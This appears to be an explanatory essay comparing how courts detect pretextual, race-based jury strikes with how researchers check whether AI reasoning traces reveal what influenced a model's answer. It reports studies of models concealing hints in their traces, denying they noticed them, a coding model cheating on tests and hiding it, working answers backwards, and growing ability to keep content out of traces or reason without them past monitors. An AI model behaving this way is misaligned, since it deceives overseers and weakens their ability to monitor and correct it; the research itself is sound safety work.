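Even if race caused the whole gap, a defendant still has to connect that gap to his own case. The U.S. Supreme Court took up this problem in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), which concerned death sentences rather than strikes. Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study by David Baldus, who later led the Philadelphia research. *The North Carolina Racial Justice Act at a Crossroads* (Smith and Weiss, 2026) reports that the study found black defendants convicted of killing white victims were the most likely to receive a death sentence.

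The Court assumed that the study was sound, but ruled against McCleskey because the study did not prove that anyone in *his* case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority also worried that a ruling for him would invite similar claims throughout criminal justice, and thought legislatures were better placed to weigh such statistics. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, described the worry about similar claims as a fear of "too much justice".

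Brennan's criticism applies to the worry about more claims but does not answer the majority's point about inference, which the North Carolina figures illustrate. In the 2023 data, prosecutors struck 650 of 1,240 black jurors. If they had struck black jurors at the same rate as other jurors, they would have struck about 320. On the same assumptions as for Sommers and Norton's experiment, race accounts for about 330 of the 650 strikes, but the totals again do not show which ones.

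By this calculation, the average chance that one of the 650 strikes depended on race is slightly more than half. The chance is above half whenever the ratio of strike rates is above 2, and in Mississippi it would be more than three quarters. But these averages cover very different jurors, and each additional fact about a juror can move the estimate in either direction. For example, the Mississippi prosecutors struck 96 percent of black jurors who had been accused of a crime and 60 percent of white ones. Within that group, race accounts for only about 38 percent of the strikes against black jurors, and the rest would have happened anyway.

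A pattern can still help a judge test a particular reason. Grosso and O'Brien point out that a reason may seem plausible in one trial but fail when the comparison includes jurors from other trials. For example, a Mississippi prosecutor might say he struck a black juror because of a past accusation, but his office has kept 40 percent of white jurors with such an accusation and 4 percent of black ones. The judge would then have strong reason to doubt that the accusation alone was enough to prompt the strike, even if there was no comparable white juror in that trial.

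### North Carolina's Racial Justice Act

Under North Carolina's 2009 Racial Justice Act, a prisoner could have a death sentence reduced to life without parole by showing that race had been a significant factor in jury strikes, or in decisions to seek or impose death, in the county, the prosecutorial district, the judicial division or the whole state. The prisoner did not have to prove that anyone had discriminated in his own trial.

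Marcus Robinson brought the first jury-selection claim to reach a hearing. In April 2012, Judge Weeks called the study by Grosso and O'Brien "valid" and "highly reliable" and ruled for Robinson. The legislature narrowed the Act that July, abolishing statewide claims and requiring proof of discrimination in the prisoner's own case. Three more prisoners won in December, and in 2013 the legislature repealed the Act. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the repeal could not apply to claims already under way. According to Justia's summary of *State v. Robinson*, the court relied in that case on the state constitution's protection against double jeopardy.

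This allowed Hasson Bacote to pursue a claim he had filed in 2010. At his 2009 trial in Johnston County, the prosecution used six of its 14 strikes on black jurors. His lawyers raised a *Batson* challenge to all six. The trial judge made the prosecutor, Gregory Butler, explain the strikes but found no intentional discrimination.

In February 2025, after almost two weeks of evidence, Judge Wayland Sermons reached a different result under the Act. The table combines findings from the North Carolina Superior Court's *Order Granting Relief Under the Racial Justice Act* (2025) with O'Brien and Grosso's estimates.

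| Strikes in | Ratio of strike rates | Ratio of odds after controls | Sermons's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 trials statewide | 2.0 | 2.61 | Not persuasive enough |
| 12 trials in Bacote's district | 1.83 | More than 2 | Race was a significant factor |
| 7 trials in Johnston County | 1.90 | More than 4 | Race was a significant factor |
| 4 trials by Butler | 3.48 | 10.31 | Race was a significant factor |
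| Bacote's own trial | 3.3 | Not estimated | Statistically significant and persuasive |

Sermons decided that the statewide study lacked "the precision and trustworthiness" to support relief, after considering the State's criticisms of how the researchers had collected the data. The researchers had recorded the detailed characteristics of all 521 jurors in the district, but only a 23 percent sample statewide. The district figures were also more directly connected to the people who had tried Bacote. However, the Death Penalty Information Center's *Focus on Race* reports only 37 strikes against 72 eligible black jurors in the district. A statistician might therefore expect the statewide figures to be more reliable, since they rest on thousands of jurors.

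Sermons also relied on sentencing outcomes and Butler's language. Every black defendant whose capital case reached sentencing in Johnston County had received a death sentence, while white defendants had a better than even chance of a life sentence. Butler had called Bacote a "thug" and, in another trial, described black defendants as "predators of the African plain".

The ruling's future is uncertain. Governor Roy Cooper had already commuted Bacote's sentence to life without parole on 31 December 2024. *NC Fights Bias Finding In Death Row Case After Clemency* (Poggio, 2025) reports that the State asked North Carolina's Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that the commutation had left nothing to decide. According to Law360's *Black Man Concedes Commutation Mooted Death Row Ruling*, Bacote later conceded that point but opposed an outside party's request that the court reconsider its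 2020 decisions. In May 2026, the court decided *State of North Carolina v. Iziah Barden*, the case of another prisoner whose sentence Cooper had commuted. But Barden had withdrawn his claim under the Act, and the justices decided only which court should hear his appeal.

Smith and Weiss wrote in 2026 that Bacote's case and its result on appeal would likely influence more than 100 pending claims. Weiss represented Bacote until 2021. By Smith and Weiss's count, five people have left death row under the Act.

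### Patterns in a model's decisions

*Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (Shastri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting the Mississippi data took seven people almost a year. An auditor with access to a language model can generate far more decisions in an afternoon. Low statistical power, the main weakness of strike counts from a single trial, is therefore much less of a problem.

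The rest of this comparison is an inference from strike statistics. Suppose a model approves about half of all loan applications. An auditor would need roughly 4,400 separate applications from each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points in their approval rates. With 100,000 from each, even a gap of half a point would usually be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The auditor then has to decide how large a gap is worth correcting, because almost any real difference will be significant.

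More data would not fix a biased comparison. If the auditor uses a bank's log of past decisions, the applicants may differ in income and debt, just as jurors differ in their views on the death penalty. Paired tests avoid this problem. A log may also combine decisions from several versions of the model or its instructions. If these versions have different approval rates and handled different mixes of applicants, the totals could show a gap that no version produced. As with trials, the auditor should first compare applicants within each version.

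An auditor can also learn more about an individual case than a court can, by running one person's application many times. Suppose a model refuses an application in 600 of 1,000 runs, but in only 450 of 1,000 when the auditor changes nothing except the applicant's religion. If the change never turns an approval into a refusal, religion accounts for 150 of the 600 refusals, or a quarter. This estimate is specific to that applicant, while a strike rate can only describe a group of jurors.

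But the bank ran the model only once, and the applicant wants to know whether that refusal was one of the quarter. Because the model's answers vary, running it even a million more times would make the estimate of the probability more precise but wouldn't answer the applicant's question.

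## Is a reasoning trace the decision itself or an account given afterwards?

A lawyer explains a strike after making it, so the explanation cannot have caused the strike. A language model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, and the words it has already written influence the words that follow, so the trace can help produce the answer. This is the most serious objection to comparing traces with the reasons lawyers give in court. If a model could not have reached its answer without the trace, reading the trace would be more like hearing a lawyer's private deliberations than hearing the lawyer defend a strike.

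Models are likely to need their traces because a transformer, the design behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If a problem has too many steps that depend on one another, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and called it lucky that they do so in ordinary language.

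A reasoning trace can come before the answer and still be an account given afterwards. If the model could have given its answer before it began to write, the trace may only justify a choice already made. The text may look the same whether the trace produced the decision or only justified it, so researchers need experiments to tell which happened.

### What the hint experiments found

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts with a feature that should not have affected the answer. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. Such features lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 traces that argued for the answer the feature favoured,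 and only one mentioned the feature.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the same idea to newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, and selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

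*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) extended the hint experiments to 11 models in December 2025. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like a tag from a verified answer key, and others reported what a user believed. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7 percent. GPT-5.2 did so in 2 percent of its trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5 percent. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

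This 20.7 percent cannot be compared with the rates from Chen and colleagues, because it includes trials in which the hint did not change the answer. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as correct. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. If the tag had no influence, the trace left nothing out, but Mehta still counts it as a failure to mention the hint. In a smaller experiment, models followed 45.5 percent of the hints about a user's opinion and mentioned 43.6 percent. Those totals could mean that the models disclosed nearly all the hints they followed, or none of them.

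After each answer, Mehta asked whether the model had noticed a hint. In the ordinary trials, the models answered yes 99.4 percent of the time, and Mehta concluded that they had deliberately left the hints out. That conclusion is too strong because, as Mehta concedes, the question itself may have prompted the answer. The question also came in the same conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading the prompt. The paper also lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint silently and then denied noticing it, far more denials than the reported rates allow. Mehta identified mentions of a hint by searching for words such as "notice" and did not have a person check the results.

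Mehta also told the models in advance to look for hints and report them. They then mentioned a hint in every trial of the main experiment, but they also reported one in 150 of 220 trials where the questions contained no hint. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 percent when the models were given the same instruction. *Batson*'s second step has a similar weakness, because a lawyer who must supply a reason will usually find one.

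### When a model needs its trace

A model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning about the question, so the hint experiments may show only what traces are like when the model does not need them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They suggested that the trace in such cases is a *rationalization*, an argument for an answer the model has already computed. They expected traces to be much more informative on tasks that a model cannot do without a trace, and their experiments on such tasks supported this.

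Their claim concerns *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see. The property may be what the model does (such as whether it cheats on a programming task), the steps it took, or the factors that influenced its answer. A trace can be a good guide to one of these and a poor guide to another. To detect a pretext, an observer needs to know which factors influenced the answer.

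In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may need its trace to reach an answer but not to take a particular factor into account. They therefore replace the simple division into necessary and unnecessary traces with four levels. The table illustrates these with a model that diagnoses patients and an observer who wants to know whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

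| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy, and the model could diagnose it without writing anything |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then allow for age in a single step |
| 2 | Taking the factor into account | Age slightly biases the necessary reasoning, and the model cannot apply its influence separately |
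| 3 | Many consecutive steps devoted mainly to the factor | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

Each level also meets the conditions of the earlier levels. Bürger and colleagues expect a trace to disclose a factor reliably only if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it. They think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues very likely met this condition, which would explain why those traces were so informative.

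A lawyer's written deliberation can leave out an influence in the same way. Suppose a prosecutor can choose between two jurors only by writing out their strengths and weaknesses. The notes are then part of the decision. But if race made one juror's weaknesses seem more serious, a reader will see the weaknesses in the notes but not how race affected the prosecutor's judgment of them.

### Measuring what a set of traces leaves out

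Bürger and colleagues measured such omissions with a form of paired test. They ran a model many times on a case that included a particular fact, such as the patient's sex, and many times on the same case without it. They then compared how often the model reached a target answer, which in the medical tasks was the correct diagnosis. In their notation, p11 is the rate with the fact in the file and p01 is the rate without it. The second 1 in each means that the model wrote a trace. From these they calculate

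R = (p11 − p01) / p11

Epidemiologists call this the *excess fraction*. Among the target answers that the model gave when the fact was present, it is the minimum share that the fact must have influenced. If the fact did not raise the rate at all, R is zero. Bürger and colleagues then divide the share of those answers whose traces cite the fact as a reason by R:

score = disclosure rate / R

They cap the score at 1. A score below 1 means that the traces cite the fact less often than it influenced the answer.

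Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 60 percent of runs when the file states the patient's sex and in 40 percent when it does not. R is then (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.33. Out of 1,000 runs with the patient's sex in the file, 600 give the correct diagnosis, and sex must have influenced at least 200 of them. If 5 percent of the 600 traces cite sex as a reason, the score is 0.05 / 0.33, or 0.15. Even if sex influenced all 30 of those diagnoses, they make up at most 15 percent of the correct diagnoses it influenced.

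The same formula fits Sommers and Norton's experiment with mock prosecutors. Participants struck the juror familiar with police misconduct 77% of the time when the juror was black and 53% when the juror was white, so R is (77 − 53) / 77, or 0.31. For the juror sceptical about statistics, the rates were 47% and 23%, so R is (47 − 23) / 47, or 0.51. The participants' explanations, which rarely mentioned race, would also get a low score.

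The excess fraction is a minimum because a factor can influence an answer that the model would have given anyway. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that relies on one laboratory value every time and is always right. Without that value, the model uses other evidence and is right half the time, so R is 0.5 even though the value influenced every diagnosis. Likewise, race may have influenced some of the strikes that Sommers and Norton's participants would have made even if the juror had been white. Because *Flowers* does not require race to be the only motive, the excess fraction may understate how many strikes are unlawful. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no court has adopted the formula.

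Bürger and colleagues also made the model answer immediately to test whether it needed its trace. They treated the trace as necessary if the model then had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the target answer. Such a result shows that the model did not have the answer ready when it began to write. It may still settle on an answer partway through, and the rest of the trace can then be justification.

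### Why a single trace cannot be classified

Bürger and colleagues explain why we cannot classify each trace by rerunning the case without the fact and checking whether the answer changes. Models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change by chance. Reusing the same random numbers does not solve the problem. Removing the fact slightly changes the probabilities of the next words, and after one different word the two traces can diverge completely, even if the model treats the fact as irrelevant.

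The test could give opposite results for two identical traces. Two runs with different random numbers may produce the same text when the patient's sex is in the file. When the researchers repeat both runs without that detail, one answer may change while the other does not. The first trace would then count as influenced by sex and the second as uninfluenced.

Bürger and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about sets of traces. They can say that at least a third of a model's correct diagnoses depended on the patient's sex, but not which ones. A pattern of strikes has the same limitation when a judge rules on the strike of a single juror.

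They also guarded against mistaking noise for influence. They scored a fact only if it raised the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points in a case, and reported it only if this happened in more than five cases of the same kind. They used one batch of runs to select the cases and a fresh batch to calculate the scores. Using the same runs for both would have favoured cases in which chance had exaggerated the effect, and the traces would have appeared to leave out more than they did.

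### A patient's sex and a thyroid diagnosis

They applied the method to four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks had to be hard enough to require a trace and have enough possible answers to make a correct guess unlikely. In one, the model chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. In another, it chose among 48 illnesses after reading an interview, and in a third it had to say which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in.

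A separate language model judged whether each trace used a fact in its reasoning or only repeated it. The researchers labelled 30 traces by hand, and the judge's labels matched 93 to 95 percent of their 498 labels. They also checked random samples from each case where the traces seemed to leave out an influence, and agreed with the judge every time.

On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct diagnoses that Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, needed its reasoning trace to reach. A field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 percent. The traces almost never cited either factor. On the second medical task, the model cited sex and age much less often than they influenced its answers.

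The model could not give the correct diagnosis without writing a trace, so these omissions are not simply rationalizations of an answer it had from the start. But it might have reasoned about the laboratory results first and taken the patient's sex into account only at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this on traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex. They found the point at which the model settled on an answer, kept its internal state up to then unchanged, and added the patient's sex only for the final prediction. Adding it this late produced about 7 percent of the usual effect, and the figure for the thyroxine field was about 14 percent. Most of the influence therefore came through the process of writing the trace, although the trace did not mention it.

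One harmless possibility is that normal ranges for laboratory values differ between men and women, and the model uses the right range without saying why. Knowing the patient's sex improved the diagnoses, so the omission is not evidence of improper bias. Bürger and colleagues also suggest that a fact may slightly bias each step of the reasoning, or that the model may reason about it internally without writing this down. They have not determined which explanation is correct.

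If a factor biases each step of a model's reasoning, the result resembles the unconscious racism Marshall warned about. A prosecutor's sincere account of a juror would not reveal that racism. This comparison is an inference, and the thyroid results do not show that a model's internal process is like a person's perception.

The score has other limits. It assumes that a trace should mention any factor with a large enough effect, but such a factor may only have tipped a series of close decisions. The score also doesn't penalize false disclosures, such as when models in Mehta's experiment reported hints that were not there, so a model that cited every fact in the file would get a perfect score. Bürger and colleagues could not test the largest models because the experiments took about 5,000 GPU hours.

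The result still partly answers the objection to the courtroom comparison. A lawyer's explanation and a model's trace do differ in timing, but even a trace that is a necessary part of the decision can leave out a factor that influenced it.

### Models are becoming less dependent on traces

The objection also has less force if a model can decide without writing anything, and newer models can do more of this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, measured how well models solve problems without a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. Both abilities could make traces less informative.

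Models get better at reasoning without a trace as they get better at predicting text, which they learn to do in *pretraining*. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. A model's control over its trace can increase with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good results, and with training on text that other models wrote. Pachocki and colleagues call the measurements of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

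Earlier findings were more encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, described reading traces as potentially far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. The November study, however, found that reinforcement learning can increase this control.

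The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reports a similar trend in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

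According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when researchers told them to, although this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

A model that can solve a 40-minute math problem without a trace can probably decide a routine loan application without one. This extrapolates from mathematics to lending, but an auditor could test it by making the model answer immediately. If those answers are usually the same as the ones it gives with a trace, the auditor has little reason to assume the decision depended on the trace.

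### Rewarded traces and coached reasons

Developers can also change traces by rewarding the ones that look good. OpenAI tries not to grade traces during reinforcement learning because it expects that enough grading would make them less informative. However, it accidentally graded them while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

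Courts put similar pressure on lawyers, and prosecutors' manuals listed the reasons judges had accepted. Developers can choose to reward only the answer, not the trace, but a judge in a *Batson* challenge has to rule on the reason itself, so courts could not avoid teaching lawyers which reasons to give.

The comparison is loose because a prosecutor can decide whether to use a reason from a list, while training changes the model itself. OpenAI's accident also suggests that limited grading may do little measurable harm, whereas courts have been ruling on lawyers' reasons for four decades.

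Training can also make traces more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, developed a method that does not grade a trace on whether it looks honest or satisfies a monitor. The model writes several traces and answers for the same prompt. A trace earns a reward if it makes its own answer more likely than the other traces do:

reward = [log(probability of the answer after its own trace) − log(average probability of that answer after all the traces)] / length of the answer

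Suppose a model writes four traces about a loan application, and one of them ends in the one-word answer "refuse". The answer's probability is 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If "refuse" had been equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because it would not have mattered which trace the model wrote.

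The method focuses on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given trace, because otherwise the model could get the reward by using ordinary words with private meanings.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which made them less informative. A language model then scored the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. The table gives the average scores on three sets of test questions and how much of the loss the new training recovered.

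| Test questions | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% |

The traces stayed fairly short, keeping between 73 and 82 percent of the reduction in length. In two of these three tests, the method recovered less of the lost monitorability than the "most or all" that Anwar and colleagues claim across their experiments.

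They also tried the method on a small programming model that usually cheated on its tests and rarely revealed this in its traces. Before the new training, a monitor that read only the traces caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4 percent and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of the honest solutions. The model also cheated less often, with the share of solutions that cheated falling from 86.3 percent to 26.6 percent.

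However, a trace can be closely linked to its answer without revealing everything that influenced both. In the hypothetical loan case with two postcodes, each trace makes its own answer more likely, so both could receive a high reward even though neither mentions the postcode. Similarly, a prosecutor's stated reason supports the strike whether or not it is the real reason.

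## Can private notes or model internals show the real reason?

A prosecutor writes notes during jury selection without expecting the defence to read them. A language model keeps no notes, but researchers can inspect its *activations*, the numbers the network calculates as it processes text. Both the notes and the activations may reveal an influence that the stated reason leaves out.

### The prosecutors' file in Foster v. Chatman

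Georgia's courts accepted the prosecutors' reasons for striking all four black jurors at Timothy Foster's trial. Years later, while challenging his conviction, Foster requested the prosecution's file under Georgia's Open Records Act and received 103 pages. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2016 opinion, on FindLaw, describes their contents, including:

- four copies of the list of potential jurors, with black jurors' names in green highlighter and a key explaining that green "represents Blacks"
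- a handwritten list headed "definite NO's", on which the first five of six names were those of the five black jurors who had qualified
- a page about the Church of Christ with the note "NO. No Black Church"
- an investigator's draft statement that Marilyn Garrett "might be okay" if the prosecutors had to pick a black juror, which someone had crossed out by hand

The list of "definite NO's" was the most damaging evidence. District Attorney Stephen Lanier had told the trial court that he considered Garrett "questionable" and had not planned to strike her. He said he gained a spare strike that morning when the judge excused another black juror, and then had to choose between Garrett and a white woman. But Garrett was already on the list. Comparing jurors could not have disproved this story, because it concerned when Lanier made up his mind. The State argued that he had misspoken, but Chief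 Justice Roberts rejected that explanation because the story took up three single-spaced pages of a written brief.

Comparing the struck jurors with white jurors Lanier had accepted was enough to discredit several other reasons. Lanier said that Garrett, at 34, was too young, but he had accepted eight white jurors under 36. He first said that his only concern about Eddie Hood, another black juror, was that Hood's son was about Foster's age, but he had accepted a white man with a 17-year-old son. He later said that the main reason was Hood's membership in the Church of Christ, but the note about a "Black Church" suggested that his objection to Hood's religion was really about race.

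The file still needed interpretation. Both trial prosecutors denied making the green marks, and neither testified about the file. The State conceded that one of them had written the "definite NO's", but nobody identified the author of the church page. The State also argued that the highlighting was innocent because *Batson* was only months old and the office was keeping careful records in case it had to defend its strikes. Roberts rejected this partly because nobody had suggested it in the previous 30 years. The "definite NO's" list connects race to a decision about whom to strike, whereas the highlighting alone proves only that the office kept track of who was black.

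Georgia's courts saw the same file and still ruled against Foster in 2013 and 2014, according to Courthouse News. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them 7–1.

### Alameda County's index cards

In 2024 a deputy district attorney in Alameda County, California, found a stack of handwritten cards about potential jurors while looking for police reports in an old murder case (Davis Vanguard, *Probe Finds Handpicking Death Penalty Jurors Can Violate Constitutional Rights*). The defendant, Ernest Dykes, had received a death sentence in 1995. *2 men released from Death Row in California sue Alameda County* (BondGraham, 2026) quotes the prosecutor's note about one man: "I liked him better than any other Jew But No Way".

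The office gave the cards to the defence. In *Order Lifting Confidentiality of Jury Selection Files*, federal judge Vince Chhabria (2024) called them "strong evidence" that the office's prosecutors had automatically excluded Jewish and black jurors from death-penalty cases. The office then reviewed 34 convictions. By March 2025, courts had given 18 people sentences less than death and 16 cases were pending, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

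Dykes, who admits the killing, left prison in 2025 after the office conceded misconduct and a judge resentenced him for voluntary manslaughter. In February 2026, another judge ordered a new trial for Franklin Lynch (Hoodline, *Alameda Death Row Case Blown Up Over Racist Tactics, Judge Orders Do-over*, 2026). In June, Dykes and another former death-row prisoner, Curtis Ervin, sued the county for a combined $572 million. More recently, KQED's *Bonta Says California’s Death Penalty Is Unconstitutional, Won’t Defend It* reported that the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, was seeking to commute hundreds of death sentences. Commutation would spare prisoners from execution but would not settle whether the strikes in their cases were lawful.

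Dykes's trial lawyers never objected, so the prosecutor never had to give a reason that the cards could contradict. The cards do contain a private reason for striking Lisa Daly, the only black person to reach the jury box. In *Complaint for Damages*, Dykes's current lawyers, Pomerantz and Tria (2026), quote notes that describe her as "evasive" and "dodging specific Q's". They argue that white jurors gave almost the same answers about the death penalty and that the prosecutor did not press those jurors.

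Even a private note can contain a race-neutral reason. The prosecutor may have been preparing an excuse, or he may have believed what he wrote, even if Daly's race made her seem evasive to him.

### Why few such records survive

Private notes can expose a pretext only if someone writes down the real reason, the office keeps the notes for decades, and the defence eventually gets them. The notes in Foster came out only through an open-records law, and the cards in Dykes only because a deputy came across them while searching for something else. Pomerantz and Tria allege that, at a meeting in 2004, a senior Alameda prosecutor planned to discredit a whistleblower and "sanitize" the files. The office itself published a statement titled *Evidence Appears to Show Cover-Up of Previous Charges of Discrimination*.

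A careful prosecutor's office would now stop writing such notes, because a court can overturn a death sentence 30 years later over one card, and a prosecutor can easily remember which jurors are black. A file without such notes is therefore weak evidence that the selection was fair.

Anything in the prompt that affects a language model's answer has to pass through the model's activations. But only someone with access to the network can record those activations, and customers of a commercial model usually see only its text.

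### How to read an activation, and how to change one

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A researcher can build one as follows:

1. Run the model on many inputs for which the property is known, such as the race of each applicant.
2. Record the activations from each run.
3. Train the classifier to predict the property from those numbers.
4. Test it on new inputs, including some from a different source.

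If the probe can identify an applicant's race, the activations contain information about race. That does not prove the model uses the information in its decision, just as the green highlighting in Foster's file did not by itself prove why the prosecutors struck anyone.

An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher averages the activations for black applicants and for white applicants. The difference between the two averages is a *direction*, and each new activation has a position along it. The researcher moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

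new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

In this formula, the direction has a length of 1. Suppose activations for black applicants average 2 along it and those for white applicants average 6, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end up at 4. Their other components stay the same. If the gap in decisions then disappears, the model was probably using what the direction represented.

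### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this method to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions designed to prevent bias, and the main results are averages across all four.

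With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white ones. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

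Asking the three commercial models for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the top-10-percent test because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone. Across the study, differences reached 12 points and consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender effects were generally smaller. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description had little effect.

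The traces did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4's longer reasoning in a test where it favoured black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, but the model never acknowledged a demographic factor in the traces. It recommended an interview for one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, describing her government IT experience as transferable in the trace. When the same résumé carried the name Todd Baker, the model counted that experience against him and rejected him.

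The researchers intervened on four open models, whose internals anyone can download. They found the race and gender directions using the invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, then moved the activations to the midpoint at every layer while the models read real résumés. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5.

The intervention also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A paired test cannot show whether a model is responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige. But the researchers had derived the race direction from names, and neutralising it greatly reduced the preference, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race.

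The intervention also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Gemma 3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts primarily to correcting bias. But if two equal groups are 12 points apart, raising the lower one to match the other lifts the average by only 6 points, so the intervention probably changed something else too.

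Karvonen and Marks also read the traces of commercial models but intervened only on open ones. They did not show for any single model both that its traces omitted race and that removing the race direction closed the gap.

### An answer worked out backwards

Researchers can sometimes follow an influence through several steps. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) using *circuit tracing*, which approximates parts of a network with simpler units and maps how they affect one another. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round the result down, and told it the user had got 4.

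In its trace, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by five to get 4, as if the cosine had led to the answer. The map of its internal steps indicated that the model had started with the user's suggested answer of 4 and worked backwards to the 0.8, using the fact that it would later multiply by five.

This is more specific than a paired test, which could show that the suggestion changed the answer but not where it entered the calculation. But the map describes an approximation of the model, and the researchers said their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

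### Does a probe detect more than a reader?

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared how well monitors that read text and probes that read activations could detect when a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. The monitors saw only the run with the hint, while the researchers determined the right verdict from a second run without it. They used a small Llama model, with about one billion parameters, and trained it to rely on hints.

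The scores below are for a version that writes out its reasoning. Each score is the chance that a monitor ranks a random case where the hint changed the answer above a random case where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect monitor would score 1.

| Monitor | Maths | Common-sense questions | Common-sense questions from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the text | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
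| Language model trained for the task, reading the text | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probe reading the activations | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

In maths, the text was as useful as the activations because the model's answer often contradicted its working. The answer disagreed with the last calculated step 79 percent of the time when the model relied on the hint, compared with 4 percent otherwise. Common-sense questions allow plausible arguments for more than one answer, so the text was less revealing and the probe did clearly better. Hiring decisions and jury strikes seem closer to these questions than to maths, but Ferreira and colleagues did not test this.

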